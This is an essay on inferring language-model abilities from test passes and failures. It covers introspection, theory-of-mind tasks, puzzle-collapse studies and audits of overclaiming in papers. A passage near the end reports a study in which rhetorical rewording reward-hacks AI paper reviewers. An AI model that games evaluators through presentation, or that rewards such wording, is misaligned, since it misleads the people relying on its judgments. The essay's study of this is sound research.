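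In a more promising test, Lindsey inserted a word into the model's reply and then asked about it. Opus 4.1 usually replied that the word was an accident, but it more often replied that the word was intentional if he had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activity. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activity to determine whether a word was its own, which is useful in a real conversation. But this effect was strongest at a different layer from the one that worked best for detecting planted thoughts, so success at one task is weak evidence about the other.

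In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) define introspection as predicting one's own behaviour, and they use no injections. Their models had to predict, for example, a word they were about to write or the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. Lindsey calls this self-modelling rather than introspection, and cites work by Song and colleagues that attributes such an advantage to similarity, since a model resembles itself more than any other model resembles it. Even under their broader definition, Naphade and colleagues found that models that did well on one of the four tasks did not reliably do well on the others.

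## From test results to having or lacking an ability

A claim that a model has an ability needs different evidence from a claim that it lacks one, because passes and failures can mislead for different reasons. Two ratios express the difference:

weight of a pass = P(pass, if the model has the ability) / P(pass, if it lacks it)

weight of a failure = P(fail, if the model lacks the ability) / P(fail, if it has it)

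A pass is weak evidence of an ability if a model without it would probably have passed too, for instance by recalling a similar question. Likewise, a failure means little if a model with the ability would probably have failed too, perhaps because the question was unclear. The same test can give strong evidence for an ability but only weak evidence against it. Suppose a model with the ability passes a hard test 60% of the time and a model without it passes 1% of the time. A pass is then 60 times as likely if the model has the ability, which makes it very strong evidence. A failure is only about 2.5 times as likely (0.99/0.40) if the model lacks the ability, which makes it weak evidence.

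### False beliefs and a transparent bag

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists have tested children for it since the 1980s with false-belief tasks. In one, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. A child who says Sally will look on the table has attributed to her a belief the child knows is false. In another, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. The child must say what Sam thinks is in the bag.

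Michal Kosinski gave tasks of both kinds to 11 language models. Keller and Eisenmann report that, to guard against memorisation, he had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models or the classic tasks do not measure it.

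A third possibility is that the tasks measure theory of mind in children but not in language models. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) illustrates this with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it sees its reflection and touches its own head. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that would not be evidence about whether the test works for animals.

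Tomer Ullman, a co-author of that paper, had challenged Kosinski's interpretation in 2023 by making small changes to the tasks. In the best-known variation, the bag is transparent plastic. Sam can see the popcorn, so she has no false belief, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believes the bag contains chocolate. Ullman concluded that whatever was inside such models was "probably not Theory-of-Mind". Both results are now dated, since they concern models from 2022 and 2023.

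They started an argument about whether failing one altered item shows that a model lacks the ability, and that argument has outlasted those models. One point in favour of Ullman's conclusion is that the altered item can distinguish a model that tracks what Sam sees from one that has learned to answer with whatever the label says. Both would give the same answer when the bag is opaque, but their answers would differ when it is transparent.

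There are two main replies. The first is that people also make more mistakes on altered items. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment by Strachan and colleagues that found this, although the models did significantly worse than the people. The second is that the error may have nothing to do with beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann report that Pi and colleagues traced many of the errors on Ullman's items to the model's failure to infer that someone looking at a transparent bag sees what is in it. When Pi and colleagues spelled out that implication, many of the errors disappeared.

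The altered item therefore shows that a high score on the original items was poor evidence of a general ability to track beliefs. Concluding that GPT-3.5 had no such ability would also require ruling out Pi and colleagues' explanation, which their results support.

### What the two sides mean by theory of mind

Hu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the phrase "has theory of mind", which can mean at least three things, each more demanding than the last:

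1. The model attributes the same beliefs and desires to a character as people do.
2. It reaches those answers by the same computation as people.
3. That computation is a theory of how mental states cause actions, which the model runs backwards to infer the mental states from what someone does.

Hu and colleagues argue that most of the positive studies test the first claim and most of the negative ones are about the second, so both sides can be right. They compare this with multiplication. A program that looks up every product in a table matches people's answers on the problems in the table, but it hasn't learned to multiply. If its owner adds an entry after each mistake, its score will rise while its method stays the same. They suspect that something similar happens when a company trains a commercial model on published examples of its failures, which they call "training away" a test.

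This explains a good deal, but the transparent bag is also a test of behaviour. A model that gets it wrong fails to match people's answers, so it also fails the first standard if that standard covers more than the classic tasks. Part of the dispute is therefore about scope, or how many kinds of story a model must handle before anyone says it matches people. The second standard, which Hu and colleagues prefer, also has a drawback. Evidence that a model computes something differently from people doesn't show that it lacks the ability, since a pocket calculator can multiply without doing it the way people do.

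### Reasoning models on altered stories

Since late 2024, companies have trained many models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several of these models on 14 items, two for each of seven kinds of alteration based on Ullman's. They wrote new stories for the items because the published ones may have been in the models' training data. A model scored 1 on an item if its answer and reasoning were both right, and 0.5 if it came close or corrected itself when questioned.

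| Model | Mean score, ten items of five other kinds | Transparent container, two items | Object on something, not in it, two items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the alterations that GPT-3 had failed on no longer caused many errors, and Claude did better with reasoning than without it. But no model solved the items in the last column. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu will see the flower as soon as he returns, but Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest.

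De Haan and colleagues suggest that these items are hard because one has to picture the scene, which fits Pi and colleagues' explanation. But the model may instead have recognised a famous story and given the usual answer. Adding the sentence "Adu can see the top of the suitcase from the door" would help to decide between these explanations. With two items of each kind, the scores are only a rough guide.

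Newer models score high on larger tests. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 399 stories that need no pictures, each with questions at several points, and counted a story as solved only if every answer was right. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 93.2%, GPT-5.4 solved 87.5%, and the people tested solved 76.1%. The hardest stories involved beliefs about another person's beliefs and desires, and ended with a question about why a character was surprised. On those, Opus 4.7 scored 57.1%, GPT-5.4 47.6% and people 25%.

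Chen and colleagues also describe errors on stories about diverse beliefs, in which a lost object is in one of two places and a child looks in the wrong one. When asked where the object really is, models sometimes named a third place or said that nobody could know. Chen and colleagues read this as confusion between belief and reality. It could also be a failure to work out the location by elimination, because the question is about the object, not the child's belief. The errors must be rare in the strongest models, which solved 98.1% (Opus 4.7) and 96.2% (GPT-5.4) of the stories about beliefs. The paper nevertheless concludes that language models lack consistent or robust theory of mind, by a standard that the people in the study also fail to meet.

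A clearer deficit appears when a model has to act on what it knows. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, had 28 models each play a text game as one of four players on two teams. The players watch objects go into containers, and some players leave the room while others move the objects. One named player must then say what is in a particular container, and a right answer earns a point. Before the player answers, the model can ask someone about a container or tell someone what is in it, which loses half a point, or pass without losing any.

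When the teammate has to answer, the model should speak up only if the teammate has missed a change. When the model has to answer and was out of the room at the end, it should ask, because the object may have moved. Always giving the same response scores 50% on either task. Without written reasoning, the most recent models judged what a teammate knew as well as people did. But no models did notably better than chance at recognising that they themselves might have missed a change, and newer models did no better at this than old ones. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at both tasks.

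This kind of self-modelling differs from the introspection that concept injection is meant to test. The model has to identify that the player called "you" missed something, which it could infer from the story alone.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

The best-known recent inference from failure comes from Apple. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary:

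- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker jumping: swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River crossing: take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
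- Blocks world: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. For all the models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then dropped to nearly zero. Close to that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits.

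Two further results seemed to count against the models. Supplying the solution method in the prompt did not help, even though the model then only had to carry it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models fail to develop generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity, and that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". In their limitations section, they described the puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

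### Replies and reruns

The first well-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and was largely written by Claude Opus. The first of its two main objections was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Any number of pairs can cross if the boat holds four or more people, but at most 2k − 1 pairs can cross if it holds *k* people and *k* is 3 or less. For puzzles with six or more pairs, Apple had used a three-person boat and counted every answer as a failure.

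The second objection was that the full answer was too long for the models to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes about 328,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, several models did very well, though he ran too few trials to measure their accuracy reliably.

The first objection is correct. The second explains less than it appears to, because 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks and most models failed before nine. Lawsen acknowledged this after correcting an error in an earlier version, and argued that models choose to stop early. The program is also ambiguous evidence. It shows that the models can express the method in code, but they could have recalled that code, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

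Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised paper that dropped towers of more than 12 disks and river crossings with more than five pairs. They also showed that errors came early. An eight-disk tower takes 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came at about the 40th. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always picked the most probable next token, so random choice of words was not the cause. Most models also failed river crossings with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

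Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both disputed puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, so answer length cannot fully explain the failures.

On river crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four when given only solvable puzzles. It also had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, although most of the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the failure at three pairs was specific to particular models.

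What remains to be explained is the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of completing all the moves is then

P(success) = 0.99^(2ⁿ − 1)

If a model has an independent 1% chance of error on each move, its chance of completing the shortest Tower of Hanoi solution without a mistake is 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. On a graph, this looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning, although the model's reasoning has not changed.

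*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested an explanation of this kind with prompts for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The disks had random labels so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as before, following the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. The paper presents this as evidence against a failure of reasoning. However, Apple observed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before the 50th move with 12 disks but after the 100th with ten, which does not quite fit. If the error rate per move were constant, the first error would come at about the same point on average in both puzzles.

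### Newer models on puzzles and hard problems

Later results on related tasks are mixed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro solves block-stacking problems, including versions with disguised blocks. The length of the model's written reasoning grew in proportion to the number of steps, as it would if the model were working through the towers in order.

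Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, found another collapse. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) Their task is to recover a hidden formula one term at a time from examples. The model receives the terms found so far and has to find the next one from

label = (combined value of the known terms) ⊕ (value of the next term)

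where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one side is 1. For every example, the model must first work out the value of all the known terms and cancel it. As the number of known terms grew, both small and frontier models became much worse at finding the next one, although the frontier models held out for longer. When the models could write and run code, their accuracy did not collapse in this way.

Koplow and colleagues always supplied the correct earlier terms, so mistakes in previous steps cannot explain the collapse. But a single step requires a lot of exact calculation. Since the model already has all the information it needs, they attribute the failure to carrying out that calculation token by token. Running code removes the need to do this. Whether "the model can solve this" is true therefore depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with a computer.

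Later results have undercut the claim that models face a fundamental barrier to hard reasoning in general. Keller and Eisenmann cite gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Koplow and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 report that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Neither result shows that a model can write out a thousand disk moves without an error, but the Olympiad result alone shows that failing to do so was a poor guide to how hard a problem models could solve.

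### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists commonly distinguish competence, the knowledge or capacity a system has, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. The distinction goes back to Noam Chomsky's work on language in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who performs well without competence by cheating and a competent student who performs badly because of panic.

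*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes experiments in which accuracy sometimes overstated and sometimes understated what models had understood. Mitchell's group gave o3, Claude and Gemini puzzles in which a rule turns one coloured grid into another, and asked for both the rule and the new grid. When the models produced the right grid from a text version of the puzzle, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. When they saw the puzzles as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid, for example because they had misjudged its size.

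The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models, arguing that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) replies by defining competence as what a model's probabilities contain and performance as how it answers when asked. One example is the grammar test that a small model passes by its probabilities but fails when questioned. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives another, in which a model that cannot produce an answer in the required format still assigns a higher probability to the right ending of a false-belief story. The proposal works less well for a puzzle with a thousand moves, because no single probability represents knowing the solution.

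The greater danger is that the distinction can explain away any result. Someone who believes that models reason can blame each failure on the format, length or wording, while someone who doesn't can attribute each success to memorisation or a shortcut. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* observes that researchers use both kinds of explanation for people but almost always the second kind for language models. Chen and colleagues, for example, suggest that adults score poorly on some stories because they overthink them or overlook details, but take the models' errors as a sign that the ability is missing. Either explanation could be right in either case, and the scores give no reason to assign them this way.

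The claim that a model has an ability but failed because of a performance limit can be tested if someone says in advance which limit is responsible, how to remove it, and what should happen then. If the model failed because the answer was too long, it should succeed when asked for a few moves at a time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. If small errors accumulate, accuracy should follow a particular curve, which it did. Critics who attribute a success to a shortcut should likewise name the shortcut and write a question on which it gives the wrong answer.

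If a performance limit applies in every situation where people want to use an ability, saying that the model "really" has the ability makes no practical difference. For example, a person who can do long division but always loses track after forty digits understands the method, but it would be unwise to rely on them for a fifty-digit division.

### A fair test of presence

A test can show that a model has an ability only if models without that ability would fail it. At a minimum, the questions must be new and the model version fixed, so that nobody can train on the test between attempts. The questions must also include cases in which the likely shortcuts fail. A theory-of-mind test therefore needs stories in which the character's belief is true as well as stories in which it is false. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from one benchmark that has both. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from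 2024, answered 36% of the true-belief questions correctly but 100% of the false-belief questions, so it would have had a perfect score on a test with only the latter, which are the classic kind.

Evidence for an ability should also come from more than one kind of task. In Ackerman's study, capable models without written reasoning answered 99.7% of direct questions about a teammate's false belief correctly. When they had to choose an action that depended on whether the teammate's belief was true or false, they averaged only 64.3%. A claim based on the questions alone would have been too broad. Passing both kinds of task would show only that a model gets the right results. Claiming that it does so the way people do requires evidence about its internal computation.

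People should take the same test as the models, under the same conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that human participants often get instructions and practice trials that models don't, which makes the comparison unfair to the models. Without a human baseline, experimenters are liable to require models to be more consistent than people are.

### A fair test of absence

Failing a test shows that a model lacks an ability only if a model with that ability would have passed. Every item must have a solution that fits within the model's output limit. The most useful control removes the need for the ability but keeps all the other demands of the task. If the model also fails the control, its original failure does not show that it lacks the ability.

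Ackerman ran a control to test whether models without written reasoning did badly at recognising their own ignorance because they misunderstood the rules or the scoring. He replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and left everything else the same. Average accuracy on the self-knowledge task rose from 53.2% to 91.9%, so the models understood the game and could choose the right action once they had the facts. He also kept the story but asked for a one-word answer about what the player knew, which removed the need to plan. Accuracy on questions about the model's own player was still only 61.5%. The failure therefore occurs when the model has to work out its own knowledge from the story, even in an easier format.

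The Apple study had one good control, a prompt that supplied the method, which ruled out the explanation that the models merely did not know what to do. The control could not separate poor reasoning from imperfect execution, because either could make a long solution fail. A better test would require only one move from a random legal position and vary the number of disks. If accuracy stayed the same from five disks to ten, accumulated errors would be enough to explain the collapse. If it fell, something besides accumulated errors would be making the larger puzzles harder.

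A single clear success refutes a claim of complete inability, so the test should also use the conditions under which the model is most likely to succeed. It should include the strongest models available, which published evaluations often omit, and try written reasoning, tools and several wordings. If the model succeeds under some of these conditions, the claim has to specify the ones under which it fails. Ackerman found that the models he tested do not keep track of their own ignorance in this game when they have to answer without writing out their reasoning. He explicitly does not claim that language models are incapable of it.

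## How often papers claim more than they tested

Researchers tend to retest findings that are famous or that they already doubt, so retested findings cannot show how common scope inflation is. Estimating that requires comparing what a set of papers claim with what they tested. Three recent audits did this, two for interpretability and one for evaluation. The interpretability audits checked for unstated assumptions and for causal wording too strong for the method. The evaluation audit checked for conclusions about AI in general. None of them measured how often conclusions go beyond the tasks tested.

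### Causal wording in interpretability papers

Joshi and colleagues report a pilot audit in their appendix. They chose 50 papers on model internals from 2021 to 2026, selected to cover the main methods rather than at random, and have not published the list. Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, extracted 186 claims, and scored each claim from 1 to 3 on how strong a causal conclusion the method can support and, separately, on how strong a conclusion the wording expresses. For method, probing scores 1 because it shows only a correlation, and patching scores 2. For wording, "predicts" scores 1, "causally affects" scores 2, and "encodes" or "the circuit" scores 3.

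gap = max(0, wording score − method score)

If researchers patch some attention heads and report that they have found "the circuit", the gap is 1. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% had a gap above zero (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not explain the gaps.

The rate depends heavily on who does the scoring. Joshi and colleagues gave the same claims and instructions to seven language models.

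| Annotator | Claims with a gap |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% |
| Mistral Large | 65.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5's rate here is nearly 12 points lower than in the original session, where it could search for papers and had human oversight. All seven models agreed on whether a claim had a gap only 48% of the time. For the wording scores, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. People checked only 43 claims against the original papers and made corrections in 16% of cases, mostly to where in the paper a claim appeared.

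The scoring rules are also debatable. "May encode" gets the same score as "encodes", and "the circuit" counts as a claim of uniqueness even if the authors only mean the circuit they found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims whose gap rested only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47%. The appendix is inconsistent about "encodes". The scoring rules treat it as the strongest kind of claim, but a checklist for authors at the end gives it as an example of the weakest. So if a paper trains a probe and concludes that the model encodes a property, the gap is the largest possible under the rules and zero under the checklist.

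Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable. One of their examples is an unnamed paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. The wording was too strong for the method, but several groups have replicated the findings.

The audit is reasonable evidence that interpretability researchers often use stronger causal language than their methods support. It provides little evidence about whether they tested enough prompts. A patching study that used only one sentence template would show no gap between language and method if its authors wrote that certain heads "causally affect" the output, even if they claimed this was true of many tasks.

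### Unstated assumptions

Causal claims also depend on assumptions. When patching changes a model's answer, for instance, researchers usually assume that the patched activity acted through the model's normal route and did not activate one that is usually dormant. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for such assumptions in ten papers, including the one on the indirect-object circuit. None had a section stating them, though six discussed some. Five papers used a good score on a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. Three more did so in part, and the other two, which did not, were about the failings of such methods.

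Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and only one person coded them, so these counts are not estimates for the field. The absence of dedicated sections is unsurprising, because the standard comes from econometrics, and interpretability researchers have not adopted it. In a larger check, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not include one. They also agreed poorly on whether the authors disclosed any assumptions (Cohen's kappa 0.26). Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a further sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would have the same effect.

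### Conclusions about "AI"

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), the much larger audit of evaluation papers, searched a database of academic publications from January 2022 to April 2026. It found 18,574 papers that test a named language model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law, education or programming. A DeepSeek model read each title and abstract and judged whether the conclusion was about the models tested or about AI as a class. "GPT-4o mini missed a third of the diagnoses" would be a conclusion about the model tested, and "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" would be about the class.

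Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about the class, with a confidence interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. The DeepSeek model labelled only about 42% as class-level, but it missed about a quarter of the class-level abstracts in a sample of 231 papers that two people had also labelled, so the researchers corrected the estimate upwards. The corrected figure is 50.2% using one coder's labels and 58.6% using the other's. The correction is also poorly grounded for papers outside the five main fields, which make up more than a third of the total but only two of the 231.

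The odds that an abstract draws a class-level conclusion rise by a factor of 1.23 with each year of publication. If half of the abstracts drew such conclusions in one year, about 55% would do so in the next. The factor of 1.23 comes from the uncorrected labels, but the trend is similar in the human labels, where the share of papers with such conclusions rose from 42% in 2022–2024 to 60% in 2025–2026.

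These figures measure how broadly papers generalize across models, not across tasks. If an abstract concluded from fifty exam questions that GPT-4o reasons like a physician, the audit would count the claim as specific because it names the model, even though the claim goes far beyond the questions. "Language models misread these fifty electrocardiograms" would count as class-level, although it is precise about the task. The audit also treats a conclusion based on a dozen leading models the same as one based on a single weak model. Thousands of the papers tested more than one model, so some of the class-level conclusions may be well supported.

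### How far behind the tested models are

A conclusion about AI as a class is riskier if the tested model is much weaker than others already available. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one available at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested and available models grew by about four points a year.

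There is strong evidence that most papers lag behind, but the size of the lag is uncertain. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text say when they ran their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap would have been 14.84 points if they had assumed no delay and 3.83 if they had assumed a year. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be unusual, since medical researchers give the date far more often than researchers who test programming, but their gap does not depend on a guess about dates.

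A result from an old model may or may not be true of newer ones. On the altered theory-of-mind stories, for example, newer models overcame some of the old failures but not others. Gringras and Salahshoor note that a result isn't false just because the model is old, but they did not rerun any of the tests.

Many papers also omit test conditions. Of 1,044 abstracts about models that can reason in writing before answering, only 2.2% state whether reasoning was switched on. The figure for full texts is 21%. This setting can determine the result, as it did in Ackerman's text game.

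### Motives and rewards

None of these audits measured why authors write as they do. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that authors may believe one model represents the rest, follow a conventional style, or want attention, but they don't settle the question. Their data offer some evidence on whether critics choose weak models in order to report failures. If this were common, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction and not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is only weak evidence that the practice is uncommon, because the labels for positive and negative conclusions were less reliable than Gringras and Salahshoor had required.

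Authors might also write broadly because reviewers reward it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI reviewers in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, using 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Two language models rewrote each paper in several ways, including once with a broader statement of scope and once with a narrower one. They were told to preserve the methods, the results and the limits of the evidence. Five language models then reviewed the originals and the rewrites on a scale from 1 to 10, where 6 is a weak accept.

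Broader wording raised the overall score by 0.14 on average, and narrower wording lowered it by 0.29. Any rewriting can change a paper's score, so the difference of about 0.43 between the two versions is a better measure of the effect of scope than either number alone. The broader versions were also 9 percentage points more likely to score at least 6. Stressing novelty or favourable evidence affected scores more than scope did. In a second round, the reviewers were told to be strict and not to reward presentation. Their scores fell by more than a point on average, but the effects of scope were about the same.

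The effect of wording differed widely between reviewers, which the averages don't show. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and the reviewers had the standard instructions, broader wording raised scores from Qwen 3.5 Flash by 0.48 but slightly lowered those from Claude Sonnet 5. Narrower wording changed scores from GPT-5.5 by less than 0.1 on average in every condition.

The experiment included no human reviewers, so it does not show that people reward broad wording or that authors write broadly for that reason. It is also weak evidence that reviewers reward overclaiming, since the rewriting models were supposed to broaden the scope only as far as the evidence allowed. Some may have gone further, because the automatic checks covered things like citations, equations and code but not whether the prose still matched the results. The effect of narrower wording is more worrying, because it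 suggests that authors can lose points with some AI reviewers for limiting their conclusions to the settings they tested.

### Summaries that broaden a conclusion

Conclusions can also become broader after publication. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific and medical texts, looking for three kinds of broadening. Suppose the original text reads "the treatment helped 60% of the participants." A summary might drop the number and refer to patients in general, change the past tense to the present ("the treatment helps"), or turn the finding into a recommendation ("doctors should offer the treatment").

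When the models summarised abstracts, the odds of a conclusion with at least one of these features were about twice as high as in the original abstracts. When they summarised full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high as in summaries that experts had written for physicians. The odds were nearly twice as high when the prompt told the models to avoid inaccuracies as when it simply asked for a summary. Summaries by three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, while for Llama 3.3 70B the odds were 39 times as high.

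These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The study covered general science and medicine, and the results may differ for AI papers. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original texts as the standard and did not judge whether those texts' conclusions were warranted. Gringras and Salahshoor did not trace how later papers cite the abstracts they audited. So neither study shows how much a claim about a language model typically broadens between the experiment and the reader.

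### The case for bold titles and generic wording

Peters and Chin-Yee consider generalisation essential to science when the evidence supports it, and they note that the public wants to know what a result means now as well as what happened to the participants. A generic sentence such as "children like sweets" claims less than a universal one, since it can refer to some, most or all children. Similarly, "language models plan ahead" need not mean that every model does so on every prompt, but this vagueness makes the claim hard to refute.

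Conventions also differ between fields. By Peters and Chin-Yee's criteria, 88 of 100 abstracts from general science journals contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of 100 from medical journals. A reader used to general science journals may take a conclusion in the present tense to be only about the experiment.

Broad titles have uses too. Someone interested in how models do arithmetic might overlook a paper called "Completing year spans in GPT-2 small". A broad claim also gives other researchers something to test. The conflicting claims about whether planning is universal, for instance, gave readers a reason to compare the papers' definitions and experiments. The disagreement would have been easier to miss if each paper had named only its own models and tasks.

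These arguments support a broad title, but they do not justify leaving the limits out of the abstract, which may be all a busy reader sees. Stating the limits takes little space. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that two sentences in the methods section can give the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and whether the claim is about the frontier or a particular tier of model. Even a title can be both specific and bold, as when Hanna and colleagues named GPT-2 and the greater-than task in their main title and kept the broader wording for the subtitle.

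## What would show that a general ability exists

Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and its developer announces that it can reason. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) uses this example to distinguish claims about criteria from claims about constructs. A criterion is something researchers can measure directly, such as the share of questions from a linear algebra textbook that the model answers correctly. A construct, such as mathematical reasoning, is an abstract quality that they can only infer from measurements. The Olympiad score is reasonable evidence of how well the model would do on the textbook questions, because the two sets of problems call for similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the model can reason, because reasoning also includes common sense and the ability to adapt.

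The evidence needed to show that a model "can reason" depends on what the developer means. The developer may mean that the model does well on many tasks that people call reasoning, that its score justifies using it for certain jobs, or that something inside it produces the right answers.

### Four kinds of evidence

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who developed the idea of construct validity in 1955, wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", not a test. The Olympiad score can therefore support the claim about the textbook without supporting the claim about reasoning.

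Psychologists first check whether a test covers the full range of the ability it is meant to measure. Their tests of reasoning include continuing a sequence, drawing conclusions from premises and planning several steps ahead. Olympiad problems leave much of this out. A test can also cover too much. Olympiad problems require careful reading and a great deal of mathematical knowledge, so a model that reasons well may still fail them.

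Researchers can look for a general ability by comparing scores across tests. If Olympiad problems measure reasoning, models that do well on them should also do well on logic puzzles (convergence). Olympiad scores should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities, such as history questions (divergence). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains why convergence alone is not enough. If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with history trivia as with other mathematics tests, the scores are not evidence of a mathematical ability distinct from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

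Finally, the score should predict performance elsewhere, for example on the algebra textbook. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a test that predicts well can be valid for making those predictions even if nobody agrees on what it measures. Successful prediction therefore doesn't show that the score measures reasoning.

### What 445 benchmarks provide

Few benchmark papers supply all of this evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024. They narrowed these to 522 with a keyword search and a language model. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected and examined 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

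| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares results with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested. The choice of questions was another weakness, since 12.3% of the benchmarks used only data that happened to be available and another 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam is weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers.

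They make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability, and say which parts of it the benchmark leaves out.
2. Measure other demands, such as a strict answer format, separately.
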